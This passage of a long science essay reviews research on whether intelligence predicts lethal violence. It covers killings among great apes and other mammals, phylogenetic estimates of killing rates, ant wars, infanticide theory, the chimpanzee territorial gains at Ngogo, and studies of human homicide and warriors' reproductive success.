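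Their mother, Chapman, who had taken part in the attack on Rose, eventually took the infant and carried her carefully. Chapman held the infant's head to her nipples, but she probably had little or no milk. The infant died the next day, and Chapman carried the body for two more days.

Gareta García and colleagues treat the infant's death as a by-product of the attack on Rose, not as infanticide. None of the adults attacked the infant, and one tried to look after her. They can't be sure whether rough handling or lack of milk killed her. If they are right that her death was a by-product, it was side-effect harm, and the adolescent's behaviour looked more like the careless way young bonobos handle captured animals than an attempt to kill.

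The researchers warn against drawing much from a single case, but it shows how a fight between communities can kill a bonobo even if nobody intends it. They also mention a 2025 report by Pashchevskaya and colleagues of wild female bonobos jointly attacking a member of their own group, as a possible exception to the rule that bonobos don't kill.

### Gorillas and orangutans

Gorillas are usually calm, but males sometimes kill infants. David Watts (1989) attributed at least 37% of infant deaths in one population of mountain gorillas to such killings. Adult males also fight each other when groups meet, sometimes fatally.

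Stacy Rosenbaum and colleagues (2016) described gorilla attacks that looked much more like chimpanzee raids. On three occasions, whole groups of mountain gorillas, including females and young animals, attacked a male from outside the group. Researchers had watched these gorillas for decades before seeing such attacks, which began only after many of the gorillas had come to live in large groups with three or more adult males. The gorillas hadn't become cleverer in that time, but a lone male now faced many more opponents. Mountain gorillas eat mostly leaves and stems, which are plentiful, so competition for food doesn't easily explain the attacks.

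Orangutans rarely kill one another, perhaps partly because they are seldom together. The first recorded fight to the death between females took place on Borneo in 2014. According to Anna Marzec and colleagues (2016), a young female attacked an older one with the help of a male, whose bites caused most of the injuries.

Male orangutans often force females to mate. A male may grab a female and hold her down while she struggles, bites and screams. Some adult males have wide cheek pads and are about twice the size of a female, while others remain smaller and have no pads. Both kinds force matings, but females resist the smaller males more often. The males rarely injure the females badly.

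Forced mating is violent, but counts of killings and wounds would largely miss it. Orangutans are among the apes that kill least often, yet their males force females to mate more often than those of any other ape. Researchers have seen no sexual coercion by male bonobos.

### Chimpanzees against gorillas

Chimpanzees and gorillas share forests in several parts of Africa and usually ignore or avoid each other. At Loango, researchers saw them meet nine times between 2014 and 2018. Every meeting was peaceful, and twice the two species fed in the same tree.

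*Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas* (Southern, Deschner and Pika, 2021) reports that the Loango chimpanzees attacked gorillas twice in 2019, killing an infant each time. In February, 18 chimpanzees returning from a patrol ran into a group of about five gorillas. The silverback knocked an adolescent female chimpanzee into the air. About nine male chimpanzees and at least one female then surrounded him, jumping on him and hitting him until he retreated. Soon afterwards, a male chimpanzee was holding a gorilla infant, which died within about 15 minutes. In December, 27 chimpanzees trapped a family of gorillas in a tree. The silverback fled, and the chimpanzees chased a mother until they got her infant.

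Southern and colleagues considered whether the attacks were hunting. Chimpanzees often eat monkeys, but they stalk them quietly and compete eagerly for the meat. In these attacks, they screamed and barked long before the deaths and quickly lost interest afterwards. They didn't eat the first infant, and one female ate most of the second.

The chimpanzees may also have attacked because they compete with the gorillas for food. The diets of the two species at Loango overlap by 60% to 80%, and both attacks came in months when fruit was scarce. The two peaceful meals were in April, when their diets overlap less. The attacks also resembled raids on other chimpanzees, since they happened at the edge of the territory, involved mostly adult males and ended in the death of an infant. The chimpanzees may have been treating the gorillas as rivals, but two cases are too few to tell.

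The researchers may have unintentionally influenced the second attack. The silverback wasn't used to humans and fled a few minutes after noticing them, which left the mothers without his protection.

A male gorilla can weigh three times as much as a male chimpanzee, so the chimpanzees won by cooperating. This is some evidence that social intelligence provides the means to harm a stronger opponent. But the same chimpanzees could have ganged up on gorillas during the nine peaceful meetings and didn't.

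### Violence within a single species

In the records that Wilson and colleagues collected, chimpanzee communities in East Africa killed at about 15 times the rate of those in West Africa, before adjusting for the number of males or population density. The difference between western chimpanzees and bonobos was small enough to be due to chance, so comparing only those two groups would give little reason to call one species violent and the other peaceful.

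Nobody has shown that eastern chimpanzees are more intelligent. Western ones have some of the most impressive tools, since many of them crack nuts with stone hammers, which eastern chimpanzees don't do. At Fongoli, in Senegal, chimpanzees bite sticks to a point and stab bushbabies hiding in tree holes. Researchers have never recorded them killing a member of another community, probably because they roam a huge area with few neighbours. (They did find the body of a former alpha male at Fongoli whom members of his own community had apparently killed.)

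Drummond-Clarke and colleagues cite evidence that chimpanzees and human hunter-gatherers kill members of other groups at similar rates, though the estimates for both are rough. Humans are far more intelligent than chimpanzees, so if greater intelligence alone made a species more inclined to kill its neighbours, hunter-gatherers should have a much higher rate of such killings.

Chimpanzees seem to use their intelligence to decide when to attack. Lemoine and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers played the call of an unfamiliar male through a loudspeaker. Chimpanzees approached it only if their party had at least three adult males. Mathematical models based on such experiments suggest that chimpanzees start a fight when they outnumber the other side by at least 1.5 to 1.

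Judging the odds in a fight takes some intelligence, but not as much as an ape has, because lionesses also weigh up numbers before they approach intruders. This judgement leads chimpanzees to attack in some cases and hold back in others. In one experiment, parties with fewer than three males usually kept silent when they heard a stranger, presumably to avoid giving themselves away.

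## Across mammals, does intelligence predict killing?

Four kinds of great ape are too few to show whether intelligence leads to killing, but there are more than 6,000 species of mammal. In *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016) collected records of more than four million deaths in 1,024 mammal species. For each species, they calculated the share of deaths caused by members of the same species. If other wolves caused 6 of 100 recorded wolf deaths, the rate would be 6%.

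Almost 40% of the species had at least one recorded killing. On average, killings accounted for 0.3% of deaths, or about one in 300. Rates were higher in species that live in groups and in those that defend territories. Killing was common among primates and rare among bats, whales and hares.

### Why related species aren't separate cases

Suppose ten species of monkey have large brains and kill each other, while ten species of bat have small brains and don't. These 20 species may not be 20 separate pieces of evidence for a link between brains and killing. If the monkeys all inherited both traits from one ancestor, large brains and killing may have appeared together only once, which could easily be a coincidence. The monkeys also inherited grasping hands from that ancestor, so hands would predict killing just as well as large brains do.

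Biologists deal with this by giving close relatives less weight. Suppose two monkey species each have a killing rate of 4% and a bat species has a rate of 1%. The ordinary average is 3%. If the monkeys are so closely related that they count as a single case, the average is 2.5%. In practice, two related species count as between one and two cases, depending on how long ago they diverged.

The same weighted average is the best estimate of the rate in the species' common ancestor. This is why Pagel (2016), in *Lethal violence deep in the human lineage*, gives 0.3% as the rate at the origin of mammals, while Gómez and colleagues give it as the average for living mammals.

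Gómez and colleagues predicted the human rate from the rates of other mammals, giving closer relatives more weight. They got 2%, which is close to their estimates for the first primates (2.3%) and for the ancestor of the apes (1.8%).

This method works only if related species kill at similar rates. A number called λ measures this similarity, and is 0 if relatives are no more alike than any other two species and 1 if they are as alike as they would be if the trait had drifted at random down the family tree. For killing, λ was about 0.6, so related species are only somewhat similar. Even chimpanzees and bonobos differ greatly in how often they kill, so the true rate for early humans could have been well above or below 2%.

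### Did early humans kill more than their relatives?

The 2% prediction comes almost entirely from animals less intelligent than humans, though some versions also included Neanderthals. If greater intelligence made a species kill more, early humans should have killed more often than predicted.

Gómez and colleagues compared the prediction with records from about 600 human populations. In the oldest samples, from 50,000 to 12,000 years ago, people had caused roughly the predicted 2% of deaths. The rate was much higher in many later periods. *How Human Violence Stacks Up Against Other Killer Animals* (Engelhaupt, 2016) gives figures of 12% for the medieval period and 1.33% for the past century. Pagel notes that these changes were probably too fast to be genetic.

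This is some evidence that being more intelligent than other primates did not make humans more murderous, but the human data are weak because most of the early evidence is bones. The comparison is also uneven, because the animal figures include deaths from accidental injuries and deaths of infants whose mothers abandoned them, while the human figures are meant to cover only violence. Early humans might have exceeded the prediction if both sets of figures covered the same kinds of death.

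Pagel argues that modern societies have reduced killing to about a two-hundredth of the predicted 2%, because their homicide rates are below 10 per 100,000 people, or 0.01%. But 0.01% is the share of living people killed in a year, while the 2% is a share of deaths. If about 800 in every 100,000 people die each year, 10 homicides are 1.25% of deaths, which is more than half the predicted rate. Many countries have far fewer homicides than that, but comparing shares of deaths still makes the decline much smaller than Pagel suggests.

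### Meerkats and bears

Meerkats, small mongooses that live in groups in southern Africa, had the highest rate of any species in the data. Live Science's *Do Animals Murder Each Other?* gives their rate, and Engelhaupt gives those for the other animals:

| | Share of deaths caused by their own species |
|---|---|
| **Meerkats** | about 20% |
| **Some lemurs** | up to 17% |
| **Yellow mongooses** | 10% |
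| **Hyenas** | about 8% |
| **Humans (predicted)** | 2% |
| **Average mammal** | 0.3% |

The ranking of mammals by how often they kill each other doesn't seem to follow intelligence. Lemurs have smaller brains for their size than monkeys do. According to KPBS (2016), chinchillas kill each other more often than brown bears do.

Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues (2016) gave some of these species the same puzzle, a metal box of food that opened with a sliding bolt. They tested 140 zoo animals from 39 species of carnivore. Bears opened the box almost 70% of the time, but none of the meerkats or mongooses, which are among the animals that kill each other most, managed it. Bears' strength and skill with their paws may have helped them, though, and one puzzle is a poor measure of intelligence.

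Whales and dolphins have some of the largest brains of any mammals, and researchers have recorded few killings among them. But Richard Connor, who studies dolphins, told Engelhaupt that people could watch a fight without realising it was fatal, because the loser may swim away and die of internal bleeding. Researchers have also seen dolphins try to kill an infant.

### Missing records

Killing is so rare in most mammals that researchers can easily miss it. If a species has the average rate, 0.3% of its deaths are killings. A sample of 50 deaths would then have about an 86% chance (0.997⁵⁰) of including no killings, so the species would probably look completely peaceful. Researchers would need to record about 1,000 deaths to have a 95% chance of including at least one killing.

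Gómez and colleagues had 50 or fewer recorded deaths for 379 of the 1,024 species. They report that their estimates held up when they repeated the analysis without these species. That makes the general pattern more believable, but a zero for a particular species may still mean very little.

Gómez, Verdú and González-Megías (2021), in *Killing conspecific adults in mammals*, show how much the estimate can depend on how well species have been studied. They found records of adults killing other adults, or at least animals past infancy, in 352 species and no such records in 1,041, so about a quarter of the species seemed to do it. When they removed the poorly studied species with no recorded killings, 195 of the 1,041 were left, and the share rose to 64%. This figure is probably too high, because they kept every species with a recorded killing, however little it had been studied. The true share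 is probably between the two.

### Infants and adults

The 2016 study combined killings of infants with killings of adults, although these are very different acts because an adult can kill an infant with little risk of being hurt by it. In meerkats, for example, dominant females often kill the pups of lower-ranking females. *Killing behaviors in rodents* lists 43 rodent species in which animals kill infants that aren't their own, and in some of these species infanticide may be the main cause of death among the young.

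Wrangham told Engelhaupt that humans are exceptional because they frequently kill adults, as only a few other mammals do, including wolves, lions and spotted hyenas. If he is right, humans and another primate could have the same overall rate of 2% even though humans mostly kill adults and the other primate mostly kills infants. Gómez and colleagues say they had to combine killings of adults and infants because researchers have studied some kinds of killing too little.

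In 2021 they looked at adults separately and concluded that most killings by males were accidents, in which two males fought so hard that one died. They found records of deliberate killing of adults in only 47 species: 24 rodents, 13 primates and 10 carnivores. Mammals therefore don't need an ape's intelligence to kill adults on purpose. Rodents make up about two fifths of all mammal species, so a primate species is still more likely than a rodent species to be on this list, but researchers have also watched primates much more closely.

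### Fighting and killing evolved separately

Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026), in *Origins of violence*, tested whether species that fight more also kill more, using data on 100 primate species, including humans. If they did, researchers could estimate killing from fights, which are common and easy to count. The study used only wild groups that people hadn't fed, and combined published observations with unpublished ones from 39 researchers.

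They measured mild aggression within groups as the number of threats, chases, hits and minor bites per animal per hour, and mild aggression between groups as the share of meetings in which it occurred. They had too little information to calculate rates of killing, so they recorded only whether it had ever occurred in each species. Adults had killed infants in 65% of the species, adults from other groups in 22%, and adults from their own group in 19%.

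They then estimated how closely the different kinds of aggression had evolved together:

| | Correlation |
|---|---|
| **Killing adults in other groups and in one's own** | 0.52 |
| **Killing adults in one's own group and killing infants** | 0.48 |
| **Killing adults in other groups and killing infants** | 0.44 |
| **Mild aggression and killing adults, within groups** | 0.09 |
| **Mild aggression and killing adults, between groups** | −0.01 |

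Primates that kill in one way tend to kill in others, but those that squabble more don't seem more likely to kill. Bonobos and chimpanzees fit this pattern. The results changed little when Majolo and colleagues adjusted for group size, diet, territoriality, and differences in size and number between males and females.

The study's estimates are imprecise. The correlation of −0.01, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.55, so a moderate link between fighting and killing is still possible. The yes-or-no measure also treats a species with one killing in 50 years the same as one that kills every year. The longer researchers watch a species, the more likely they are to see at least one killing of each kind, which could make the kinds of killing look more closely linked than they are. Majolo and colleagues found killings of adults in seven species that the 2021 study had listed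 as never killing adults.

### Has anyone tested intelligence directly?

Majolo and colleagues suggest that demanding mental skills, such as planning an ambush and working out how many attackers it needs, help animals kill adults. If so, more intelligent species might kill adults more often. But nobody seems to have published a test of whether brain size or performance on cognitive tests predicts rates of killing across mammals. The 2021 study tested seven traits, including diet, group size and weapons such as antlers, but none was a measure of intelligence.

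The study closest to this question is probably Cowl and Shultz's *Large brains and groups associated with high rates of agonism in primates*, which compared 45 populations of 23 primate species. In species with larger brains, each female had more conflicts with other females. Brain size accounted for about a third of the variation in this rate, but it did not predict how often any particular pair of females clashed.

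This is weak evidence that intelligence leads to violence, because many of these conflicts were trivial, such as one female giving up her place to another. The study also left out males, who do most of the killing of adults. Cowl and Shultz's main results don't adjust total brain size for body size, although bigger primates generally have bigger brains. Conflict may also lead to intelligence rather than result from it, since living with many rivals could favour females clever enough to cope with them.

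Joining forces in a fight can help animals kill. *Socioecology, but not cognition, predicts male coalitions across primates* (2014) examined 86 groups from 38 species and found that cognitive ability did not predict how often males joined forces in fights. However, males that join forces rarely kill anyone.

A proper test could use a model such as this:

log(*k* / (1 − *k*)) = *a* + *b* × log(brain) + *c* × log(body) + *d* × group size + *e* × territoriality

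Here *k* is the chance that an animal that died was killed by a member of its own species. If *b* were clearly above zero, species with large brains for their body size would kill their own kind more often than similar species with relatively small brains. The researchers would need to run the model separately for infants and adults, account for how closely the species are related, and give more weight to species with more recorded deaths.

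They would also need a good measure of intelligence. Brain size is available for many species, but *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates* (Powell, Isler and Barton, 2017) reports that studies of which traits accompany large brains have contradicted each other, even within primates. A result that appeared with only one set of brain measurements wouldn't be convincing. Puzzle scores measure ability more directly but exist for far fewer species. A modest start would be to compare the scores of Benson-Amram's 39 carnivores with how often those species kill.

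### Wars between ants

Animals "from primates to ants" fight other groups of their own species, as Morris-Drake, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) put it in *Variation between species, populations, groups and individuals*. No other animal except humans fights on a scale close to that of ants. Melissa Thomas and colleagues (2006) estimated that about 15 million workers died in six months at the borders between enormous colonies of Argentine ants in southern California.

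An ant's brain has roughly 250,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Argentine ants recognise their enemies by chemicals on the surface of the body. Dangsheng Liang and Jules Silverman (2000) found that when workers ate a certain kind of cockroach, they picked up its chemicals and their nestmates attacked them. A few simple responses like this, in millions of ants at once, are enough to produce a war.

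Some biologists call an ant colony as a whole intelligent because it can solve problems that no single worker understands, such as finding a short route to food. But a colony can fight a war without any ant understanding it. Ants also risk less by fighting than most animals do, since workers usually don't reproduce and the colony can replace them. Their wars show that organised killing doesn't require intelligent individuals, but they don't show that intelligence has no effect on killing in mammals.

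Some ants hold back from fighting when the two sides are evenly matched. Bert Hölldobler (1976) watched honeypot ants in Arizona settle disputes by display. Hundreds of workers walked around each other on stiffly stretched legs, and hardly any died. When one colony was much stronger, its workers raided the other's nest, killed or drove out the queen, and carried off the young to work for them. The ants may judge the enemy's strength by something as simple as how often they meet an opponent that isn't already occupied with another ant.

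## Does competition over reproduction explain harm better?

When a dominant female meerkat kills another female's pups, the group's helpers have more time and food for her own litter. Competition over reproduction seems to explain such killings better than intelligence does, and biologists have also used it to explain much of the violence by apes and people.

Biologists distinguish a behaviour's evolutionary cause, the reason natural selection favoured it, from its immediate cause, what makes the animal do it at the time. Male house mice show the difference. Many kill any pups they find, but a male that has mated stops about three weeks later, when his own pups would be born. Glenn Perrigo, Cully Bryant and Frederick vom Saal (1990) kept males under artificially short or long days and found that the change depended on the number of days and nights since mating, not the number of hours. The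 immediate cause is therefore something like a day counter in the brain that starts at mating. The evolutionary cause is that males with such a counter killed fewer of their own young, even though the mice need not understand fatherhood.

A chimpanzee that helps to kill a stranger likewise needn't want offspring. He may be angry, frightened or excited, and he surely doesn't foresee that more infants will be born in his community years later. If males with such feelings left more surviving offspring than others (that is, had higher fitness), those feelings would spread.

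Intelligence and competition over reproduction can therefore both contribute to the same killing, since an animal may use its intelligence in a fight that it has evolved to join readily. It is more useful to compare how well each predicts who kills whom, and when.

### Why males have more to fight for

The biologist Robert Trivers explained in *Parental Investment and Sexual Selection* (1972) why males usually fight more than females. He defined parental investment as anything a parent does for one offspring that improves its chance of surviving but leaves the parent less able to invest in others. A female chimpanzee invests eight months of pregnancy and several years of milk in each infant, while a male needs to invest only a few minutes. Trivers argued that members of the sex that invests less will compete with each other for mates of the sex that invests more.

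Suppose a community has ten males and ten females, and each female raises four infants in her lifetime. If the top male fathers half of the 40 infants, he has 20, and the other nine males average about 2 each. Suppose one of those nine could fight for the top position, with a one in four chance of winning and a three in four chance of dying childless. Fighting would give him an average of 5 offspring instead of about 2. A female has much less to gain. Even if winning such a fight let her raise 7 infants instead of 4, her average would fall below 2.

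The theory is not specific to males. Among jacanas, tropical water birds, the males sit on the eggs and look after the chicks, and the females are larger and fight each other for territories that contain several males. Stephen Emlen and colleagues (1989) removed some females from their territories in Panama. New females soon moved in and attacked the chicks, which freed the males to care for new eggs.

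Biologists have since corrected part of Trivers's reasoning. Richard Dawkins and Tamsin Carlisle (1976) pointed out that past investment alone gives a parent no reason to invest more. Researchers now pay more attention to how many males and females are ready to mate at any one time, which parental investment strongly affects.

### Killing infants to father new ones

The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy applied this kind of reasoning to infanticide in 1974, after studying langur monkeys in India. A nursing mother usually can't conceive. If a male who has just taken over a group kills her infant, she becomes fertile sooner and he can father the next one.

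The male may control the group for only a short time. Suppose he will control it for 27 months, pregnancy lasts 7 months and an infant needs milk for 12 months. If he waits 12 months for a mother to wean another male's infant, his own infant will still be nursing when a rival replaces him. If he kills the other male's infant and the mother conceives a month later, his own infant will be weaned after 20 months.

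In the largest test of Hrdy's idea, Lukas and Huchard (2014), in *The evolution of infanticide by males in mammalian societies*, compared 260 mammal species. Researchers had seen males kill infants in 119 of them. This was more common where males and females live together in stable groups:

| How the species lives | Number of species | Share with infanticide by males |
|---|---|---|
| **Groups of both sexes** | 112 | 66% |
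| **Alone** | 78 | 40% |
| **Groups of females** | 31 | 23% |
| **Pairs** | 39 | 18% |

Infanticide by males was also less common among species that breed once a year (28% of them, compared with 76% of other species). In these species, a mother who loses her infant usually can't conceive until the next season anyway, so the killer gains little. In species with infanticide, top males fathered a larger share of the young (67%, compared with 35% in species without it) and kept their position for about half as long relative to the usual gap between births. The 35% figure comes from only five species.

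Females have evolved a defence against infanticide. They mate with several males, so a male who kills an infant risks killing his own offspring. Males in such species tend to have large testes, because their sperm compete. Lukas and Huchard found that testes grew larger after infanticide had evolved, and that infanticide later disappeared in some species where they had become very large. It could have disappeared without the males becoming less intelligent. Hrdy praised the study in The New York Times (2014).

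Competition for mates doesn't explain all infanticide. *A Direct Observation of Infanticide by a Female Free-Ranging Dog* cites a later survey by Lukas and Huchard, who found records of females killing infants in 89 of 289 species. These females seem mainly to be protecting food and other resources for their own young. Other explanations include hunger and abnormal behaviour in crowded or disturbed places. *Sexually Selected Infanticide in a Polygynous Bat* notes that several of these explanations could be true at once.

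The evidence from chimpanzees is mixed. *Intra-community infanticide in wild, eastern chimpanzees* reviews 35 killings of infants by members of their own community. The victims were about six months old on average, so their deaths could have made their mothers fertile again years earlier. But in the 16 cases where observers knew the attackers' sex, only males attacked in eight, only females in six, and both in two. The chance to father the mother's next infant can't explain why females attacked, though they may have been removing competitors for food.

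### What Ngogo's chimpanzees gained by killing

Chimpanzees also kill their neighbours, as they have at Ngogo in Uganda. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the killers' community gained anything. Between 1998 and 2008, the Ngogo community killed 21 members of neighbouring groups, 13 of whom lived to the north-east. In 2009, it expanded into 6.4 square kilometres of that area, enlarging its territory by 22%.

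The researchers compared the three years before the expansion with three years after it. They started the second period eight months after the chimpanzees moved in, because any infant born sooner would have been conceived on the old territory.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Births** | 15 | 37 |
| **Chance of dying before age three** | 41% | 8% |
| **Young surviving to three, for a female who lives to 50** | 2.2 | 7.4 |

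The bottom row is a projection, which assumes that conditions stay the same throughout the female's life.

More food probably helped the mothers conceive and feed their infants. The infants may also have been safer, because there were now fewer chimpanzees nearby from other groups, and these outsiders often kill infants. All the infants at Ngogo had fathers from the community, so its males also gained offspring.

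Wood and colleagues ruled out some other explanations for the rise in births. Fruit in the old territory had not become more plentiful, and Arizona State University's *Lethal aggression, territorial expansion in wild chimpanzees lead to more births* (2025) adds that it may have declined slightly. The rise was also not due to more females being without a young infant. They had to check this because a mother who loses an infant soon becomes fertile again, so a run of infant deaths before the expansion could have caused a run of births after it.

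Still, this is a before-and-after study of one community, with no similar community that didn't expand for comparison. A disease that struck in the three years before the expansion and then passed could have produced much the same figures. The numbers are also small. The 41% death rate before the expansion means about six deaths among 15 infants, and the 8% rate afterwards means about three among 37. Wood and colleagues estimate that infants were 5.7 times as likely to die at any given age before the expansion, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 21.5.

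Even if the killings caused the whole improvement, a male who stayed home would have shared in it without taking any risk. So the benefit to the community doesn't fully explain why individual males join in, although the risk is small when eight of them attack one victim. The benefit also didn't last for everyone. The community later split and its members began killing each other, perhaps partly because it had grown so large.

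### Is killing an adaptation?

Brian Ferguson, who blames human disturbance for much chimpanzee violence, had raised a different objection years earlier. In Horgan and Ferguson's *Anthropologist Finds Flaw in Claim that Chimp Raids Are “Adaptive”* (2014), he accepts that chimpanzees sometimes fight over food and that this can be useful to them. But biologists normally call a trait an adaptation only if natural selection shaped it for a particular function, and Ferguson denies that selection gave chimpanzees a tendency to weaken rival groups by killing outsiders whenever it is safe.

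He tested this with the records that Wilson and colleagues had collected from 18 communities. If killing weakens rivals, he argued, chimpanzees should kill many more males from other communities than from their own. He set aside nine exceptionally violent years at Gombe and Ngogo. In the other 417 years of observation, chimpanzees killed nine weaned males from other communities and eight from their own, a net gain of one. When he also counted male infants, the result was a net loss of three. With the violent years included, the net gain was nine males in 426 years, or one every 47 years.

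Adding up the communities like this is questionable. Chimpanzees who kill a neighbour have one rival fewer, whatever happens to the males in another forest. Richard Wrangham, whom Ferguson quotes, argues that natural selection depends on the average benefit of killing, so it can favour killing even if most killings achieve nothing. Suppose nine communities out of ten gain nothing from killing and the tenth does as well as Ngogo. The average number of surviving young per female would rise from 2.2 to 2.72. This 24% increase is very large by the standards of natural selection. Killing would spread if the harm to the killers' own reproduction were smaller than this gain and their offspring inherited the tendency.

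Evidence from Ngogo can't settle the dispute, because Ferguson already regarded the community as exceptional. Researchers need more communities where they can compare births after successful raids with births after failed ones.

### Why bonobos are different

Bonobos are a harder test, because they compete over reproduction too but hardly ever kill. One explanation is that male bonobos have less reason to fight over females. Female chimpanzees and bonobos have a pink swelling that grows when they are ready to mate. Female bonobos start having full swellings again while they are still nursing and can't yet conceive, so more of them are receptive at any one time. Hashimoto, Ryu and colleagues (2022), in *Physical, behavioral, and hormonal changes in the resumption of sexual receptivity*, give these figures:

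| | Males per receptive female |
|---|---|
| **Bonobos at Wamba** | 2.8 |
| **Chimpanzees at Mahale** | 4.2 |
| **Chimpanzees at Gombe** | 12.3 |

The long swellings also hide when a female can conceive. Gareta García and colleagues mention this as a likely reason why nobody has recorded infanticide by male bonobos, since no male can be sure that an infant isn't his. And if males have enough receptive females in their own group, they have less to gain by attacking neighbouring groups.

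Another explanation is that female bonobos restrain the males. *Drivers of female power in bonobos* (Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) combined 30 years of records from six wild communities. Males gave way in 61% of their conflicts with females, although they are larger. Females formed 85% of their alliances against a male, and they had more power over males where they formed alliances more often. Having several sexually receptive females at once made no clear difference to female power, but it could still reduce fighting between males.

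Female power varied widely between bonobo communities. Males gave way in only 18% of conflicts with females in one community in 2016, but in 98% in another in 2020. If female alliances were all that kept males from killing, we might expect killings in the communities where females had little power, though there are too few such communities to be confident.

A third explanation is the food supply. According to *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos*, some researchers think bonobos have more food than chimpanzees, and a steadier supply of it. Females can then stay together all year instead of scattering to find fruit, which lets them form alliances and choose gentler males. Bonobos also don't compete with gorillas, because gorillas don't live south of the Congo River.

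Recent evidence makes this less convincing. Surbeck, Supple and colleagues found in a 2026 preprint, *Ranging and territoriality in African Apes*, that bonobos travel further each day than chimpanzees and have larger ranges, which is unexpected if they have plenty of food close by. They also divided the distance each ape travels in a day by the width of its range. A higher score means that the ape can patrol its borders more easily. Chimpanzees and bonobos had similar scores, so ease of patrolling doesn't seem to explain why chimpanzees defend their land more fiercely. *Attractiveness of female sexual signaling predicts differences in female grouping patterns* suggests that female bonobos gather mainly around females with sexual swellings and that food has little effect on this, although its measure of food availability is indirect.

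Other explanations don't depend on reproduction. Ishizuka, Takemoto and colleagues (2020), in *Comparisons of between-group differentiation in male kinship between bonobos and chimpanzees*, found no evidence that male bonobos spare their neighbours because they are related to them. But they point out that bonobos travel in parties containing almost half the group, so a large party rarely meets a lone stranger. *The founder sociality hypothesis* traces part of the difference between bonobos and chimpanzees to the first few apes that crossed the Congo River. If those apes happened to be sociable, chance may partly explain why bonobos are peaceful.

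Whichever explanation is right, bonobos do not seem to be peaceful because they are less intelligent than chimpanzees.

### Young men who kill

Martin Daly and Margo Wilson applied similar ideas to people in *Homicide* (1988). In every society for which they found figures, men killed other men far more often than women killed other women. In the 1972 Detroit killings they studied, both the killers and the victims were often young, unmarried men without jobs, and many had quarrelled over an insult or some other small matter.

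Daly and Wilson thought these men were competing for status. In most societies, men with higher status have found it easier to marry, and a young man with no wife, job or money has the most to gain from a risky fight. The immediate cause is usually anger at being humiliated in front of others, and the men are rarely thinking about having children.

According to the United Nations, men make up about 90% of homicide suspects worldwide, or nine men for every woman. Finnish men with low intelligence scores were 3.6 times as likely to have a felony conviction as those with high scores. The two figures cover different crimes, but sex seems to predict killing much better than intelligence does.

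Marriage fits the theory too. Robert Sampson, John Laub and Christopher Wimer (2006) followed men who had been delinquent boys in Boston and found that the odds of a man committing a crime were about 35% lower when he was married than when he wasn't. But this may also be because wives keep their husbands away from old friends, or because men tend to marry when they are already settling down.

Evolution explains much less about how many killings a society has. Daly and Wilson compared Chicago with England and Wales and found that men's risk of killing rose and fell with age in almost the same way in both places, but the rate in Chicago was about 30 times as high. Young men in both places inherited the same tendencies, so the difference must come from things like guns, poverty and policing.

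### Do warriors have more children?

If evolution favoured violent men, they should have had more children than peaceful men, at least in the past. The anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon studied this among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. Chagnon (1988), in *Life histories, blood revenge, and warfare in a tribal population*, reported that 44% of men aged 25 or over had taken part in killing someone. Men who had killed had about three times as many children as men who hadn't:

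| Age | Children of men who had killed | Children of other men |
|---|---|---|
| **20–24** | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| **25–30** | 1.57 | 0.86 |
| **31–40** | 2.83 | 2.02 |
| **41 and over** | 6.99 | 4.19 |
| **All** | 4.91 | 1.59 |

Much of the threefold difference comes from age, because older men have had more time both to kill and to have children. More than half of the 137 killers were over 40, compared with about a fifth of the other men. If the killers had had as many children as other men their age, they would have averaged 3.0. They actually averaged 4.9, so after accounting for age, they had about 1.6 times as many children.

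Ferguson disputed even this smaller advantage, in a debate that Traditions of Conflict's *Yanomami Warfare* describes. He argued that headmen tend to have several wives and have usually killed, so a man might have more children because of his position and not because he killed. He also objected that Chagnon had counted only living men. Suppose surviving warriors average 5 children and peaceful men average 4. If a quarter of warriors die young with only 1 child each, the average for all warriors is also 4, and the advantage disappears.

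In *Life histories, blood revenge, and reproductive success among the Waorani of Ecuador*, Beckerman, Erickson and colleagues (2009) tried to avoid this problem by asking 121 elders about their relatives as well as themselves. The Waorani may have had the highest homicide rate known to anthropologists. Among 95 warriors, the more aggressive ones had lower reproductive success than the milder ones. Beckerman and colleagues suspect that the timing of revenge raids explains the contrast with the Yanomamö, because a killer can benefit from his reputation only if his enemies leave him alone long enough to raise a family. *When cooperation begets cooperation* reports that two Waorani men took part in or provoked most of the raids, until their enemies killed them both.

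The results were different again among the Nyangatom, herders in East Africa who raid their neighbours for livestock. Glowacki and Wrangham (2015), in *Warfare and reproductive success in a tribal population*, found that older men who had raided often in their youth had more wives and children than other men of their age. A Nyangatom man must give the bride's family many animals to marry, so captured livestock can help him marry and have children, even though his immediate motive for raiding may be just to get cattle.

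Violence therefore seems to help men reproduce in some societies and not in others. Women don't always prefer violent men. *Androgen Receptor Gene Polymorphism, Aggression, and Reproduction in Tanzanian Foragers and Pastoralists* reports that many women of the Datoga, a herding people, said they would avoid marrying tall, large men because such men might be dangerous.

### Too many men, or too few?

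If men fight over women, there should be more violence where men outnumber women. China seems to fit this prediction. Lena Edlund and colleagues (2013) estimated that a growing surplus of young men accounted for about a seventh of the country's rise in crime.

But Ryan Schacht, Kristin Rauch and Monique Borgerhoff Mulder (2014) reviewed the research and found that some studies linked violence to a surplus of men and others to a shortage. Schacht and two other colleagues (2016) then found more violence in American counties where men were scarce. They suggest that men who have many women to choose from are less likely to settle down with one, and so keep competing for longer. Violence may also cause the shortage, because some men are killed or imprisoned.

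These results show a weakness in the theory. If its supporters can explain a rise in violence by either a surplus or a shortage of men, neither result is good evidence for the theory unless they predicted it beforehand. Lukas and Huchard's study is more persuasive because infanticide could easily have been just as common in species that breed once a year.

Testosterone, which men have much more of than women, is a possible immediate cause, but its measured links to aggression in people are weak. Shawn Geniole and colleagues (2020) pooled the research and found a correlation of 0.05 between a person's usual testosterone level and their aggression, which corresponds to about 0.3% of the variation. The correlation was 0.11 for short-term changes in testosterone. When researchers gave people testosterone, the estimated effect was 0.05, and the true effect could be zero.

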